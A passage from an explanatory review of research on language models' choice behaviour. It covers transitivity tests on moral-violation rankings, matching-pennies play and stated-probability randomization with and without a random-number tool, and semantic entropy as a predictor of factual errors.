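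Seven scenarios make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues showed each language model every pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They asked for only the number of the worse situation, 1 or 2. With the temperature at 1 and reasoning switched off, they recorded the probability of each number as the first token. They left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities.

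The two single-ranking models are simple to check, but with seven options a mix of rankings has to satisfy 87,472 conditions. Instead of checking each condition, Wasson and colleagues used a computer to search for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities in a set.

| Language model | Weak utility (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Mix of rankings (of 12) | Blocks unchanged by order (of 6) |
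|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Far more sets fit the weak utility model (36) than chance would produce. If a coin toss settled the majority choice on each pair, only about one set in 416 would fit. Most of the 24 failures were narrow. In 15 of them, only one of the set's 35 possible groups of three scenarios contained a cycle. Such a set would have scored 97% on the measure Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios, the share of groups that are transitive.

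The majority choices within a set usually come close to a single ranking. Far fewer sets fit a mix of rankings, and Gemini and Llama 4 had none. Wasson and colleagues note that a mix could be desirable, because some researchers argue that a system with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments.

### Rankings that change with the order of presentation

When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two scenarios in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 blocks, counting even the smallest change. In the three blocks where GPT-5.2's results changed, only one or two of its 21 majority choices differed. For DeepSeek, one to three majority choices differed in the blocks where it had a ranking in both orders.

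Among the other language models, Gemini, Llama 4 and Grok each reversed 20 of their 21 majority choices in one block. Position therefore decided nearly every answer in these blocks, yet all six choice sets fit the weak utility model.

In the original order of its most severe block, Grok judged a man who stops his wife from leaving home to be the worst offender and the joking ambassador the least bad. In the reversed order, it judged the ambassador the worst and the husband the least bad. This second ranking passed all three tests, so in every pair Grok gave at least 90% of the probability to the choice that matched it.

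If every pair lists its scenarios according to one fixed sequence, a position effect can produce a perfect ranking, because a language model that always picks the first option would reproduce that sequence. If the order within pairs is more scrambled, the same habit would usually create cycles. So when each pair is shown in only one order, passing these tests is weak evidence that a language model is comparing the violations, and failing them is weak evidence that it has compared them incoherently.

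*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tests language models for transitivity but treats position effects separately. It presents each question's options in both orders and counts a changed answer as a failure of completeness, the requirement that a chooser have a definite comparison between any two options. By this standard, Gemini's reversed block contains few preferences to rank.

### What averaging does

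Wasson and colleagues also averaged the 12 probabilities that each language model gave for each pair of concerns. The averages for GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok fit both the weak utility model and a mix of rankings. All four language models ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and they mostly agreed on the concerns in between. Only Llama 4 still failed both tests. None of the five fit the high certainty model.

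Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, because the averages have a structure that most of the separate sets lack. If every set fits a mix of rankings, their average always does too, because a mix of mixes is itself a mix. But sets that don't fit can also average to one that does. Suppose the percentages in one order are 90, 90 and 60, as in the fourth row of the table above, and reversing the order changes them to 10, 10 and 40. Neither set fits any mix of rankings, but their average is 50% on every pair, which fits easily.

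Averaging sets of choices that each follow a ranking can also produce a set that follows none. In one set from the paper's example, X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% and X beats Z 90%. In another, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set follows one ranking, but the averages (55%, 75% and 45%) form a cycle in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X.

The rankings from the averages matched none of the separate sets for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave on the fourth block in both orders. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differed from one of their own sets only in the order of two neighbouring concerns.

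The averages may therefore contain real information about how the language models respond to the scenarios. People's ratings of wrongness support this. Averaged over the six blocks, they put physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged rankings match this order except that liberty and emotional care trade places. Averaging may have cancelled the position effects and left a shared tendency to judge more severe scenarios worse. That would explain why the four rankings agree, but it would not show that any of these systems ranks physical care above loyalty as a principle, because the physical-care scenario was more severe than the loyalty scenario in every block.

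### The same tests on people

Regenwetter and colleagues tested 28 people on trade-offs between moral violations. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and a mix of rankings. The high certainty model did poorly, so people did not follow one ranking with only rare errors. A statistical comparison of the models favoured the mix of rankings.

People and language models may differ less than the comparison with 13 sets out of 60 suggests, because the human probabilities are estimates from repeated trials. The test can therefore only show whether someone's answers are consistent with a mix of rankings. Suppose a person's true probabilities are 95%, 95% and 85%. The joke beats the traps 15% of the time and the other reversals add up to only 10%, so no mix of rankings fits. But with 20 answers per pair, chance would typically move the difference between those figures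 by about 10 percentage points, so this 5-point violation would often go unnoticed. A language model with the same probabilities would fail the test, because its probabilities can be read exactly.

Pooling responses may also matter. Wasson and colleagues cite the human study as an example of research that aggregates responses across items, conditions or blocks, so the closest comparison may be with the language models' averages. Like people, four of the five models passed the same two tests on those averages and failed the high certainty test. Most people also ranked physical care first and loyalty last.

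An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows how much the method can matter. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between simple gambles. They sampled answers, pooled the two presentation orders and counted a violation only when the evidence against transitivity was substantial. They found 11 violations in 600 tests, and a mix of rankings usually described the choices best.

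That is almost the opposite of the result for moral violations. Pooling the orders and allowing for sampling error both make the test easier to pass, but the method may not explain the whole difference, because the gambles were also easier to compare, each set had only five options, and the language models were older. Song and colleagues also reset the random number generator to the same few starting points before each question, so the answers to different pairs shared random draws, although the statistical test treats them as independent.

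Other human evidence suggests that unstable choices need not be incoherent. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose between works of art, brands and gambles, with 15 repetitions of each pair. Their preferences were unstable, but all of them made choices consistent with a probabilistic model of transitivity.

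### How much the failures count

Errors that are equally likely on every pair can't explain why 47 of the 60 sets failed the mixture test. Suppose a chooser draws from several rankings and also presses the wrong button on 10% of trials, whatever the pair. These errors move every choice probability towards 50% in the same proportion, and the resulting probabilities still fit a mix of rankings.

Errors that differ from pair to pair can produce a cycle. Someone might always judge the traps worse than the grade but be unable to compare the joke with either, and pick whichever scenario comes first when she is stuck. If the grade comes before the joke and the joke before the traps, her choices form a cycle, even though her one definite preference is coherent. Averaging the two orders would remove the cycle. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities for every set, so anyone could average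 the orders within each block and repeat the test. Their own averages combine the six blocks as well as the two orders, so they cannot show how many failures come from position alone.

Some sets may have failed by only a tiny amount. Llama 4's only high-certainty set did not fit a mix of rankings, and neither did at least two of GPT-5.2's. These sets resemble the last row of the first table, where one ranking describes almost every choice. Measuring how far each set falls outside the range that a mix could produce would be more informative than counting passes. The count also depends on how much rounding error the computer search tolerates, and the paper has only a placeholder for that number.

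The verdict can also depend on temperature. The percentages 90, 90 and 60 fail at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 75%, 75% and 55%. The joke then beats the traps 45% of the time, which is less than the 50% total for the other reversals, so the set passes. Temperature never changes the weak utility verdict, which depends only on the majority choices.

These results are still evidence against describing the answers as draws from a mix of coherent rankings, at least for Gemini and Llama 4, which never passed the mixture test on a separate set. GPT-5.2's answers are closer to one ranking with errors. For language models that answer in one token, the mixture model can only describe a pattern in the probabilities, because nothing like a change of mood or taste happens between answers.

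A language model that writes a reasoning trace could behave differently, because one trace might focus on physical harm and another on loyalty, and each could lead to a different ranking. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning makes choices more transitive, and they acknowledge that the first token can differ from the answer a language model gives when it writes at length. Sampling many traces for each pair would bring back the estimation problems of the human experiments. A more direct test would have the language model judge all 21 pairs after a single trace, and check whether each run follows a ranking and whether the ranking changes between runs.

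## Matching pennies and instructions to randomize

In some games a player does best to be unpredictable. If a penalty taker always shoots left, goalkeepers will learn to dive left, so the taker has a reason to vary on purpose. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero also varies its answers, but that doesn't ensure it plays such games well, because the right mix of choices depends on the game and the sampling software only draws from whatever probabilities the network produces. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models can choose a good mix and whether they can carry one out.

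### The game and its equilibrium

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. If the base prize is $10 and Row's largest prize is eight times that, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
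| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game. If Row always played Top, Column would play Right, so Row would switch to Bottom, Column to Left, and Row back to Top. Both players therefore have to randomize, and each is willing to do so only if both options have the same average payoff.

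Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column expects 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right, which are equal only when p is 1/2. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 80q + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal only when q is 1/8. If Row's largest prize is k times the base prize, the same calculation gives q = 1/k, while p stays at 1/2.

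So raising Row's prize should change Column's behavior but not Row's, because Column has to play Left rarely enough that Top is worth no more than Bottom.

People do not play this way when they play only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), Row players split about evenly when k was 2, but 96% of them chose Top when k was 8. The effect is much weaker when people play repeatedly. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports that Row players in earlier repeated games chose the option with the largest prize 59% to 64% of the time. In its own 50-round games in Beijing, the rate was within three percentage points of one half. The average seems to be this close mostly because it combines people who individually played other mixes.

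*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) explains the results of several such games by combining risk aversion with quantal response equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player chooses noisily, taking the better-paying option more often, and correctly anticipates how often the other player picks each option. The usual version applies the softmax rule to expected payoffs. Noise makes Column play Left more than one time in eight, so Top pays more than Bottom and Row plays it more than half the time. In the game above, however, no amount of this noise alone makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time. People who chose Top 96% of the time may have reasoned more simply, for example by treating Left and Right as equally likely, which makes Top worth $45 on average and Bottom $15.

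### Six models in the game

Foster gave the game to three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single choice against another participant and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize, and nobody received any money.

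To separate strategy from position effects, Foster replaced the names of the actions with neutral letters and wrote twelve versions of each prompt. The versions combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions and two listing orders. Each decision took place in a new conversation. The base prize was $10, $100 or $1,000, and its size made little systematic difference. These results are from runs in which the models wrote a reasoning trace first, with the temperature at 1 or, for Haiku, at the provider's default.

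| Model | Top, k = 2 | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50% | 97% | 97% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50% | 99% | 95% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 98% | 98% | 34% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49% | 64% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

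At the highest prize, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for humans. But when the open-weight models gave a single letter without reasoning, only Gemma stayed close to the human figure, choosing Top 97% of the time at k = 8. Qwen chose it 65% of the time and Nemotron 55%. Gemini may also have learned about the human result in training. In the $100 games, Foster found the name Goeree or Holt in 42% of Gemini's replies or reasoning summaries when it played Row at k = 4, and in 27% at k = 8.

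The models chose Top even though they could find the equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of replies from games with k at 4 or 8, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. These three models computed the equilibrium mix correctly in 45 of the 48 replies, and in all 48 they then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

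The even splits at k = 2 arose because each action came first in half the prompts and the models, playing as Row, nearly always chose the action listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. The totals look like equilibrium play, but anyone who knew the listing order could have predicted nearly every choice, as with most models' choices between identical portfolios.

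When playing Column at k = 2, some models did vary their answers to the same prompt. Two Gemini replies to the same prompt agreed half the time, as two tosses of a fair coin would. Agreement was 58% for Qwen, 68% for Luna, and between 84% and 100% for the other three models.

Gemma and Haiku came closest to the equilibrium as Column when k was 4 or 8, and their answers also varied within each prompt. The sampled replies suggest that this had little to do with mixing. When the answer was Right, the reply mostly cited Right's larger weight in the equilibrium. When the answer was Left, the model had broken a tie by looking at the two players' joint earnings, since only Left gives Row a chance at the large prize. Because the software samples the reasoning trace, chance affects which of these arguments the model makes. The share of Left then depends on how often each argument appears, which need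 not be related to 1/k. Indeed, neither model's share changed by more than three percentage points between k = 4 and k = 8, while the equilibrium share halves.

### Raising the temperature

Foster varied the temperature only for the open-weight models and only when they answered immediately. He tried settings from 0.25 to 2 and kept a setting only if at least 95% of the first replies were valid. No setting above 1.5 passed. At a temperature of 2, Gemma gave an invalid reply to the game 13% of the time. The table compares the lowest setting with the highest one that passed for each model. "Less common action" is the average share of replies that went to the action the model chose less often in a given prompt.

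| Model | T | Less common action | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 9% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.25 | 31% | 65% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 1.5% | 97% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 7% | 96.5% | 32% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 | 18% | 60% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 36% | 55% | 54% |

All the shares of Top and Left moved towards one half, as the softmax rule predicts whatever the payoffs are. One half is the equilibrium share for Row, but Column's equilibrium share of Left is 12.5%, and Gemma's share moved further from it. A model could therefore look like a better player at a high temperature just because the equilibrium happened to be an equal mix.

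### Instructions to choose with a given probability

In the game, a model can pick the wrong mix or fail to carry out the right one. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the model to choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. He used nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100.

When π was not 1/2, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. For Gemma to choose a letter one time in three at a temperature of 1, that letter's logit would have to be 0.69 below the other's. Gemma never chose the less likely letter in these answers, even at a temperature of 1.5, which suggests that the gap between the logits was typically about 10 or more.

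Qwen did better without reasoning. At a temperature of 1, it chose the less likely letter in 15% of replies, close to the 17% that perfect randomization would give. But it did not follow the individual instructions well, giving a letter with a stated probability of 1/100 more often (18%) than one with a stated probability of 1/10 (12%). Nemotron favoured the letter that the instruction named first, and chose it 56% of the time when its stated probability was 1/100.

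Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. With reasoning, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter whenever π was not 1/2. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840, down from 1,450 without reasoning. When the instruction gave a letter a probability of one third, no model chose it more than 4% of the time. A reasoning trace involves a random draw for each token, but in these replies the draws changed the wording and almost never the answer.

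By Foster's keyword count, 68% of Qwen's traces and 88% of Nemotron's include a statement that the model cannot produce a random outcome. In 65% of Gemma's traces and 82% of Nemotron's, the model states the result of an imagined draw.

An imagined draw helps only if its results are random too. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o follow the standard procedure for a 70–30 split by picking a number between 0 and 1 and answering A if it was below 0.7. In 200 attempts, every number it picked was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of replies.

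Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise. In eight models, the share of 1s jumped from almost none to almost all as p passed 50%. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature of 2 made essentially no difference. The stated probabilities also outweighed the model's strongest preferences between words. When "sun" and "moon" had equal stated probabilities, Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time, averaged over both word orders. When the stated probability of "sun" was 49%, Gemini never chose it, even when "sun" came first.

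So the models could tell 49% from 51%, and they picked the more probable option. They also did this when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. In one of Yang and Zhang's problems, the model had to assign a fragment of genetic sequence that matched genes A and B equally well. Earlier fragments had matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times, and the goal was for the final counts to reflect how active the two genes were. Five models correctly concluded that they should answer A with 40% probability, then answered B almost every time.

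Foster contrasts this habit with human probability matching. In the classic experiments, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If one comes on at random 75% of the time, they could be right 75% of the time by always guessing it. Instead, they tend to guess it about 75% of the time, which makes them right in only 62.5% of trials. The contrast is real, but the tasks are almost opposites. The models fail to match the probabilities when instructed to, whereas people tend to match them even though they would do better by always choosing the likelier light. Foster did not give people his instruction, so this comparison doesn't show how well they would follow it.

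### Where the failure comes from

Jang and colleagues also read GPT-4o's logits. With no instruction about probabilities, the logit for A exceeded the logit for B by 6.5. Telling the model to choose A 70% of the time widened the gap to 14.75, but a 70–30 split at temperature 1 requires a gap of only 0.85. Producing that split from a gap of 14.75 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, the model would choose B only about six times in 10,000.

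Most of this rigidity seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Jang and colleagues tested models on five target distributions before and after this training. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution.

| Model | Error before instruction tuning | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
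| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The models without instruction tuning saw three worked examples in the prompt and most of the tuned ones saw none, so the difference could partly reflect the prompts. To check, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added the weight changes from Qwen's instruction tuning in four equal steps. The error rose steadily, from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. Extra training on code, without instruction tuning, did not increase the error.

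Reinforcement learning on questions with a single correct answer, which Yang and Zhang suspect is the cause, may contribute to the error but cannot fully explain it. OLMo-2's error had already risen to 0.32 after training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Mistral's error more than doubled, though its public description mentions no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A good score on one target can also be luck. The tuned Llama model came within 2 percentage points of a 70–30 target, but when it was told to simulate a fair coin, its answers split about 91–9.

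GPT-4o's average error was about 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single reply, whether it wrote out the probabilities or listed 20 example answers, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time. Writing out the probabilities is easy because the prompt already contains them. Producing the list is harder, but the earlier entries are in the model's context, so it can generate each new entry to keep the totals right.

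### Choices that depend on earlier ones

A model can keep the totals right without choosing at random. Yang and Zhang asked models for two answers in one reply, with the probability of a "1" just below one half. The first answer was nearly always 0 and the second nearly always 1. They then asked for ten answers, with a 15% probability of a "1" for each. Ten independent draws would contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time, but most of the models gave exactly one much more often.

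Such regularity can be mistaken for skill. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that larger models are good at generating samples, and that their samples sometimes fit the target distribution better than a true random sampler's. But a true random sampler's samples deviate from the target by chance, so a closer fit on average is a sign that the model's draws are not independent.

Foster found the same problem when he showed models their earlier choices. Each model made ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models came within about five percentage points of an even split. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while we would expect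 about 12 to do so by chance.

When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen did so in 41, compared with about 12 expected by chance. When the probabilities were unequal, the other four models still gave the likelier letter almost every time, even though they had access to a record of their choices that didn't match the instruction.

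People also switch between heads and tails too often when they try to invent a series of coin tosses. They switch in roughly 60% of steps and produce too few long runs. Five of the six models switched far more often than that. The comparison holds only when the model's earlier choices are in the conversation. Across fresh conversations, most of these models gave the same letter again and again.

Models' choices between equally rewarding options depend on the past in another way. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets 100 times, with a 25% chance of gold on either. The models saw the results of their earlier visits but did not know the odds. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.5, DeepSeek's choices averaged 50% for each planet over 200 runs, but the standard deviation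 between runs was 45 percentage points because most runs stayed almost entirely with one planet. Independent fair choices would give a standard deviation of 5 points. People in an earlier study had a standard deviation of 18 points, so they also had favourites, but much weaker ones. Even at a temperature of 2, the standard deviation was 37 points for DeepSeek and 36 for Gemini. Staying with one planet doesn't reduce the average reward when the odds are equal, but a player who doesn't know they are equal learns little about the other planet.

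### A source of random numbers

In another condition, Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Foster told them only that the tool was available if they found it useful, and left them to decide what to do with the number. On the stated-probability task, all six models used the tool in at least 99.5% of decisions. They almost always applied a correct rule, usually choosing the letter if the number was below its stated probability. The table gives the average error over the nine probabilities, in percentage points.

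| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Error expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the tool, the models were about as accurate as a perfect randomizer making the same number of decisions. Without it, they had lacked a source of randomness they could apply to the choice. Ordinary sampling does not provide one, because the software applies the random draws token by token, and the model cannot access the numbers or compare them with a threshold.

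The tool helped less in matching pennies, where the model also had to decide whether to randomize. Foster estimated how much an opponent who had studied a model's replies could gain, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Used the tool, k = 2 | Used the tool, k = 4 or 8 | Top at k = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
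| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 55% | 26% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 94% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 62% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 62% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 7% | 99% | 24% | 11% |

For Haiku and Luna, an opponent's remaining gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Nemotron used the tool nearly as often and could carry out a mix, but it often chose the wrong probabilities. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of the correct 12.5%, so an opponent could still gain.

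This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can vary its choices on purpose. Haiku used a tool to get a random number, and its action depended on the result, much as some people will pay for a coin toss. The prompt may have encouraged this, since offering only a random-number tool may suggest using it. Foster notes that his design does not separate the effect of the number from that of the paragraph describing the tool.

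A hint alone would not explain Gemma's behaviour, however, because Gemma saw the same paragraph in every game. It used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where it would otherwise have picked the first action on the list, but in only 7% when k was larger, much as someone tosses a coin to break a tie. To be unpredictable in this game, Row has to mix evenly even when Top carries by far the largest prize. Only Haiku, Luna and Nemotron came close to doing so.

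## Semantic entropy: variation in meaning across sampled answers

In Foster's tests with stated probabilities, models usually wrote a different reasoning trace each time but gave the same answer. Counting different texts would have made the answers seem to vary a great deal. The same problem arises whenever a model answers in its own words, because "Ankara" and "It's Ankara" are different texts but the same answer.

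Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Researchers developed it to detect factual errors, on the theory that a model that hasn't learned a fact will tend to give different answers each time it is asked.

### From sampled answers to a score

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method. The researcher samples several answers to one question, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, works out the probability of each group, and computes the entropy of those probabilities:

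H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. The score is zero when all the answers are in one group, and highest when they are spread evenly over many groups.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Turkey. Seven answers name Ankara and three name Istanbul, and all ten are worded differently. Grouping the answers by meaning gives two groups with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.61 nats.

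If we treated each text as a separate answer, we would have ten answers with a probability of 0.1 each and an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as for ten answers naming ten different cities. Of the 2.30 nats, 0.61 come from the difference between the two cities and 1.69 from differences in wording among answers that name the same city. Grouping the answers by city removes the 1.69, so the result is more informative than a count of distinct texts. The remaining 0.61 measures only variation in the content of the answers, whatever caused it.

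Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They use a smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, to judge each pair. They give it the question along with each answer, because "Ankara" on its own doesn't state anything. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new group if it matches none. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand for each of two sets of questions, and about 93% and 95% were correct.

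If the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher multiplies them to get the probability of each answer, then adds the probabilities of the answers in a group to get the group's probability. In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

The sampled answers are only some of those the model could give, so their probabilities don't add up to one. Later papers rescale them so that they do. The formula printed in the 2023 paper instead averages −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. The formula therefore does not estimate the entropy, although the paper describes it as unbiased. Scores from different papers may measure different quantities as a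 result.

The other way is to count the answers in each group and use each group's share of the total, as in the Ankara example. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. It needs only the text of the answers, so they could use it on GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time.

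### Predicting wrong answers

The usual test is whether questions a model gets wrong have higher scores than questions it gets right. Researchers summarise the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got right. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

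Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from 2022, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on questions from CoQA about a passage given to the model.

| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy without grouping, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers fell into an average of 3.9 groups when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Entropy is more informative than the number of groups because it also depends on their sizes. For example, nine-to-one and five-to-five splits both form two groups but have entropies of 0.33 and 0.69.

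Grouping improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 in these tests. The gain was much larger in the *Nature* study, where the models answered in full sentences. Over 30 combinations of model and task, the AUROC averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for the ungrouped version. Grouping may have mattered more there because full sentences can express the same answer in more ways.

Semantic entropy can also predict errors just because it is higher on questions that look hard. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, looked for a signal for when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A simple formula based on the number of digits and operations in the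 problem did about as well without any sampling, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83.

The result was different on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the number of calculation steps in the official solution. So semantic entropy can distinguish problems a model gets right from problems of similar length that it gets wrong. Few other studies make this comparison, and without it a high AUROC may be weak evidence that a score measures the model's own uncertainty.

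### The effect of temperature

Kuhn and colleagues also varied the temperature and found that raising it made the answers more varied but less accurate. Semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5 on both sets of questions.

At a temperature of 1.5, many answers to the CoQA questions were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 grouping judgements at this temperature, and only 61% were correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Entropy without grouping then predicted errors better than entropy with grouping. These results come from an early generation of models, and several later studies sample at a temperature of 1.

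The temperature also affects the score directly, even when the grouping is perfect. If a model answers in one token and only two answers are likely, the temperature and the gap between the two answers' logits determine the entropy.

| Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

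With a gap of 2, the leading answer has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2, so the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats even though the network produces the same logits. A score of 0.37 could also come from a gap of 1 at T = 0.5, so it means little unless we know the temperature.

In this simple case, raising the temperature does not change the questions' order by entropy, because a smaller gap gives a higher entropy at every temperature. The AUROC depends only on this order, so with exact probabilities it would stay the same. But a fixed threshold would not work across temperatures. For example, a rule that flags any score above 0.5 would flag the answer with a gap of 2 at T = 2 but not at T = 1.

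Top-p truncation also affects the estimate. With top-p at 0.9, the gap of 2 gives an entropy of zero at T = 0.5, because the software discards the weaker answer. Small samples add error too. At T = 1 without truncation, ten draws will all give the leading answer 28% of the time, and the counting version then gives an entropy of zero. On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 with three samples per question, and about 0.86 with either five or ten.

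### When a model repeats the same mistake

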